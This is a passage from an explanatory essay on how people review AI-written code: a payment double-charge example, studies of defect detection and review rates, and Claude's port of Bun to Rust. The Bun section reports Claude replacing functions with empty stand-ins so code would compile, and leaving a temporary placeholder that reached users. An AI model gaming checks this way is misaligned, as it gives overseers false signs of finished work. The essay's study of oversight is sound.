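| Charge the customer for the order | `cards.charge(...)` | `test_charges_the_customer` |
| Don't charge again for a repeated notification | The `if` statement and `processed.add(...)` | None |
| None | `retries=3` | None |

A reviewer finds the missing test by tracing forwards and the unrequested retries by tracing backwards. Retries are sensible in most programs, but in this one they can cause the fault the shop wanted to avoid.

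The next job is to look for an input on which the program and the requirement disagree. Sending `n1` twice in a row isn't one, because the program skips the second copy. The list of assumptions suggests better candidates, such as two copies that arrive together on a server that handles several requests at once:

| Step | First copy | Second copy | Charges to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that `n1` isn't in the set | | 0 |
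| 2 | | Finds that `n1` isn't in the set | 0 |
| 3 | Charges 40 | | 1 |
| 4 | | Charges 40 | 2 |
| 5 | Adds `n1` to the set | Adds `n1` to the set | 2 |

Ana pays twice. Anyone at the shop can see that this is wrong without reading the program.

A reviewer can check whether the tests cover a key piece of logic by removing it and running the suite again. Here, the reviewer deletes the `if` statement and its `return`, and the suite still passes, so no test checks for repeats. The reviewer adds a test that sends `n1` twice in a row, and the suite now fails without the `if` statement. But the original program passes the new test too, and still charges Ana twice when the copies overlap. This step can therefore reveal that a test is missing, but not that the tests are sufficient.

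A review of the plan, before any code existed, could have caught most of this sooner. The plan would have been to skip known ids, charge the card, and then record the id. A reviewer might ask what happens if the program stops between the charge and the record. The next copy would charge Ana again. Recording the id first doesn't help, because then a stop at the wrong moment means she never pays. A better plan is to send the card company a key that identifies the order. Many payment companies carry out only one charge per key and return the first result if the same key arrives again:

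```
def handle(note):
    cards.charge(note.customer, note.amount, key=note.order, retries=3)
```

This version handles repeats, overlaps and restarts, and makes the retries safe, but it relies on new assumptions. If the card company deletes keys after a day, a copy that arrives two days late will cause a second charge. A customer who pays for one order in two instalments will be charged only for the first.

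Nobody appears to have measured how well this sequence of steps works on AI-generated code. The available experiments mostly show what people do when they choose their own methods.

### How many faults do people find?

The most informative experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the checks supplied with the task. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

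Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. After 34 of the 43 misses with a recorded rating (79%), participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts out of 71 |
|---|---|
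| Did more than run the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Nearly all participants did some extra checking, but in 23 attempts it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. Of the 40 attempts that examined a risk specific to the task, 26 ended in a repair, compared with 2 of the other 31. Better programmers may be more likely both to examine such risks and to repair defects, so the method may not explain the whole difference. The result still fits the advice to look for an input where the program's behavior differs from the requirement.

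One task was to total a member's approved, refunded and cancelled charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example did not reveal the fault, and neither did testing a cancelled charge, though that was a reasonable check. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund did reveal it, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After participants had seen the results of their first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though they did extra checks about as often as before. Their checks seem to have become better targeted, but practice could also explain some of the improvement.

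Participants also seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

The 39% shouldn't be taken as the rate for professional review. The participants were aged 19 to 35, only seven considered themselves advanced, and one said the tasks felt too low-stakes to merit much effort. The maintainers in METR's study were closer to professional reviewers, but that study measured whether they would merge a patch, not how many known faults they found.

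Other experiments examined whether people review code differently when they believe AI wrote it. In one by Singh and colleagues, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Telling them that AI had written it made no clear difference, but they accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. In a study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, people who knew that a language model had written the code did more to validate it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker on 32 participants, but people had written all the code and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated, so the study is evidence about reactions to the label.

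The largest sample is in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), where 917 students worked with AI code that sometimes contained planted bugs. Students solved the exercise in nearly 90% of the 2,636 sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the bugs they noticed.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. One tested an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The tasks involved answering questions, not programming. A list of assumptions may help more when reviewers have to write it themselves, because they can't simply accept what the agent wrote, but nobody seems to have tested this.

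This evidence is thin because there are few controlled studies, most are small, and several used students or planted faults. None provides a detection rate for experienced engineers reviewing large changes from a current agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight research it draws on predates agents that work for long periods. Checking one suggested function is quite different from checking a change to several files by an agent that revised its plan as it worked.

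### What reviewers say and what they do

Professional developers say they are more careful with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they require more evidence for these changes. If some uncertainty remained, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for one written by a person. Respondents also relied less on test coverage and more on thinking through the critical cases themselves.

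Their behaviour looks less strict, although the studies cover different people. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) found that developers looked at the changed lines after 67% of the agent responses that altered code, and rejected 10% of the changes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some developers treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. Others do part of the review beforehand by setting limits for the agent or planning the work with it.

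*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests made by a person with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. The contributors may have checked the code themselves, which leaves no record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between the share of AI-written changes that people reviewed and the higher share for other changes. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so it may come mostly from prolific contributors whose work gets little review.

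### When output doubles

Reviewers also have to fit review around other work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and engineers could use AI tools without spending limits.

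The company reached the goal. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI, an increase of about 46% after allowing for changes that affected everyone. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

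The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Applied to the growth in volume, these percentages give roughly the following picture:

| What a person did | For every 100 pull requests before | For the 310 that replaced them |
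|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Nothing | 11 | 99 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Automated review filled much of the gap, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. AI reviewers can find many bugs, though they may make the same misreadings as the system that wrote the code. For the typical reviewer, approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a good change closely and have nothing to add.

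The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and a fault like the double charge could take longer than two weeks to appear.

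Fagan's method would have been too slow for this volume of code. If a developer's 44 monthly pull requests were all of median size, they would contain about 2,700 lines. Inspecting them at 150 lines an hour would take 18 hours of meetings, or 72 hours of work for a team of four.

### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the language Zig, and it had crashes and memory leaks that Rust's compiler would prevent. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. The change added just over a million lines and took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains how he gained enough confidence to merge the change. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and his is the main account of the project.

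He read many passages side by side with the original, but nobody could have read everything in that time. At Fagan's pace, with four hours of meetings a day, one team would have needed more than six years. These checks replaced most of the reading:

- Before any translation, Claude wrote a guide to converting Zig patterns into Rust and a table showing how long each piece of memory must last. AI reviewers checked both documents, and Sumner read over them.
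- Two further sessions of Claude reviewed every piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
- Bun's existing tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system they made up 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million assertions. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged only when they had all passed on every platform.
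- When he saw a recurring mistake, Sumner changed the instructions instead of the code. For example, Claude at first got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and tested the parsers for various file formats on 100 billion automatically generated inputs. That led to about 15 more fixes.

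Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since repaired. He explains four of them:

| Difference between the versions | Effect |
|---|---|
| A step inside an assertion ran in every Zig build, but Rust leaves such assertions out of release builds | Live reloading of edited files broke in some projects |
| The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, but the Rust function stopped with an error | Reading such text crashed the program |
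| The port used a stand-in value of 64 where the original had 2,048 | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it |
| Zig processed colour codes before inserting a package name, and Rust did so afterwards | The name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr` |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different in each. These errors are hard to find by reading because the two versions match line for line.

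Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a very good result, even allowing for unreported faults. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained it. As of July, however, Bun had released the new version only as a preview.

The project also had two advantages that most generated work, such as a new payment system, lacks. The old program defined what the new one should do, and a huge test suite that didn't depend on the language already existed. But copying the original also meant copying its mistakes, including an error in the Zig code that couldn't be triggered in practice until the lower limit on file names exposed it.

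### Should people review specifications instead of code?

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman argues that if people can't read all the code, they should review the specification instead. De Moura expects specification to become engineers' main work. A specification is usually much shorter than the code, and it is written in terms that experts in the subject can judge. One of Zietsman's test programs decided when an aircraft needed maintenance. Maintenance is due when the aircraft reaches a limit on either flying hours or flights, but the program waited until it had reached both limits. An aircraft engineer would spot that mistake immediately in a written rule, while a programmer who didn't know the rule could miss it in the code.

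The objection is that code contains decisions that no specification mentions. The shop's requirement was one clear sentence, and a careful reviewer would have approved it. The retries appear only in the code. Someone could have written "retries must not cause a second charge", but only if they already knew that the program retries.

The Bun port is an even clearer case. Its specification was that the new version should behave like the old one. All 19 regressions violated that specification, so more work on it would not have exposed them. A person reading the code might have caught at least one, because Claude had left a comment beside the stand-in value of 64 explaining that it was temporary until a later phase of the work supplied the real one. Two AI reviewers were supposed to check every line, but the value still reached users.

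People can also misjudge specifications. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaufman and colleagues titled *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a small piece of specification, so people who review assertions instead of code won't necessarily judge them well. Automated tests of a specification, using examples of right and wrong results, can partly make up for poor human judgment.

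Someone also has to understand the code later. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of practitioners said unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. Sumner argues that Bun's team can maintain the Rust version because anyone who understood the Zig code will understand it. If a program is generated from a specification that nobody has read, no one has that familiarity to draw on.

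There is good reason to review specifications first, since an error in one affects everything built from it, but little reason to review only specifications. A more workable approach is to use the specification to decide which code to read. Code that doesn't trace back to any requirement is worth reading, as are comments that mention a shortcut and any action that is hard to undo, such as moving money, deleting data or sending a message. In the payment program, these criteria select only the line that charges the card, which contains the retries.

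He et al. recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review. Size would be a poor basis for that decision. The payment program is only six lines long, so a rule exempting small changes would let it skip review.
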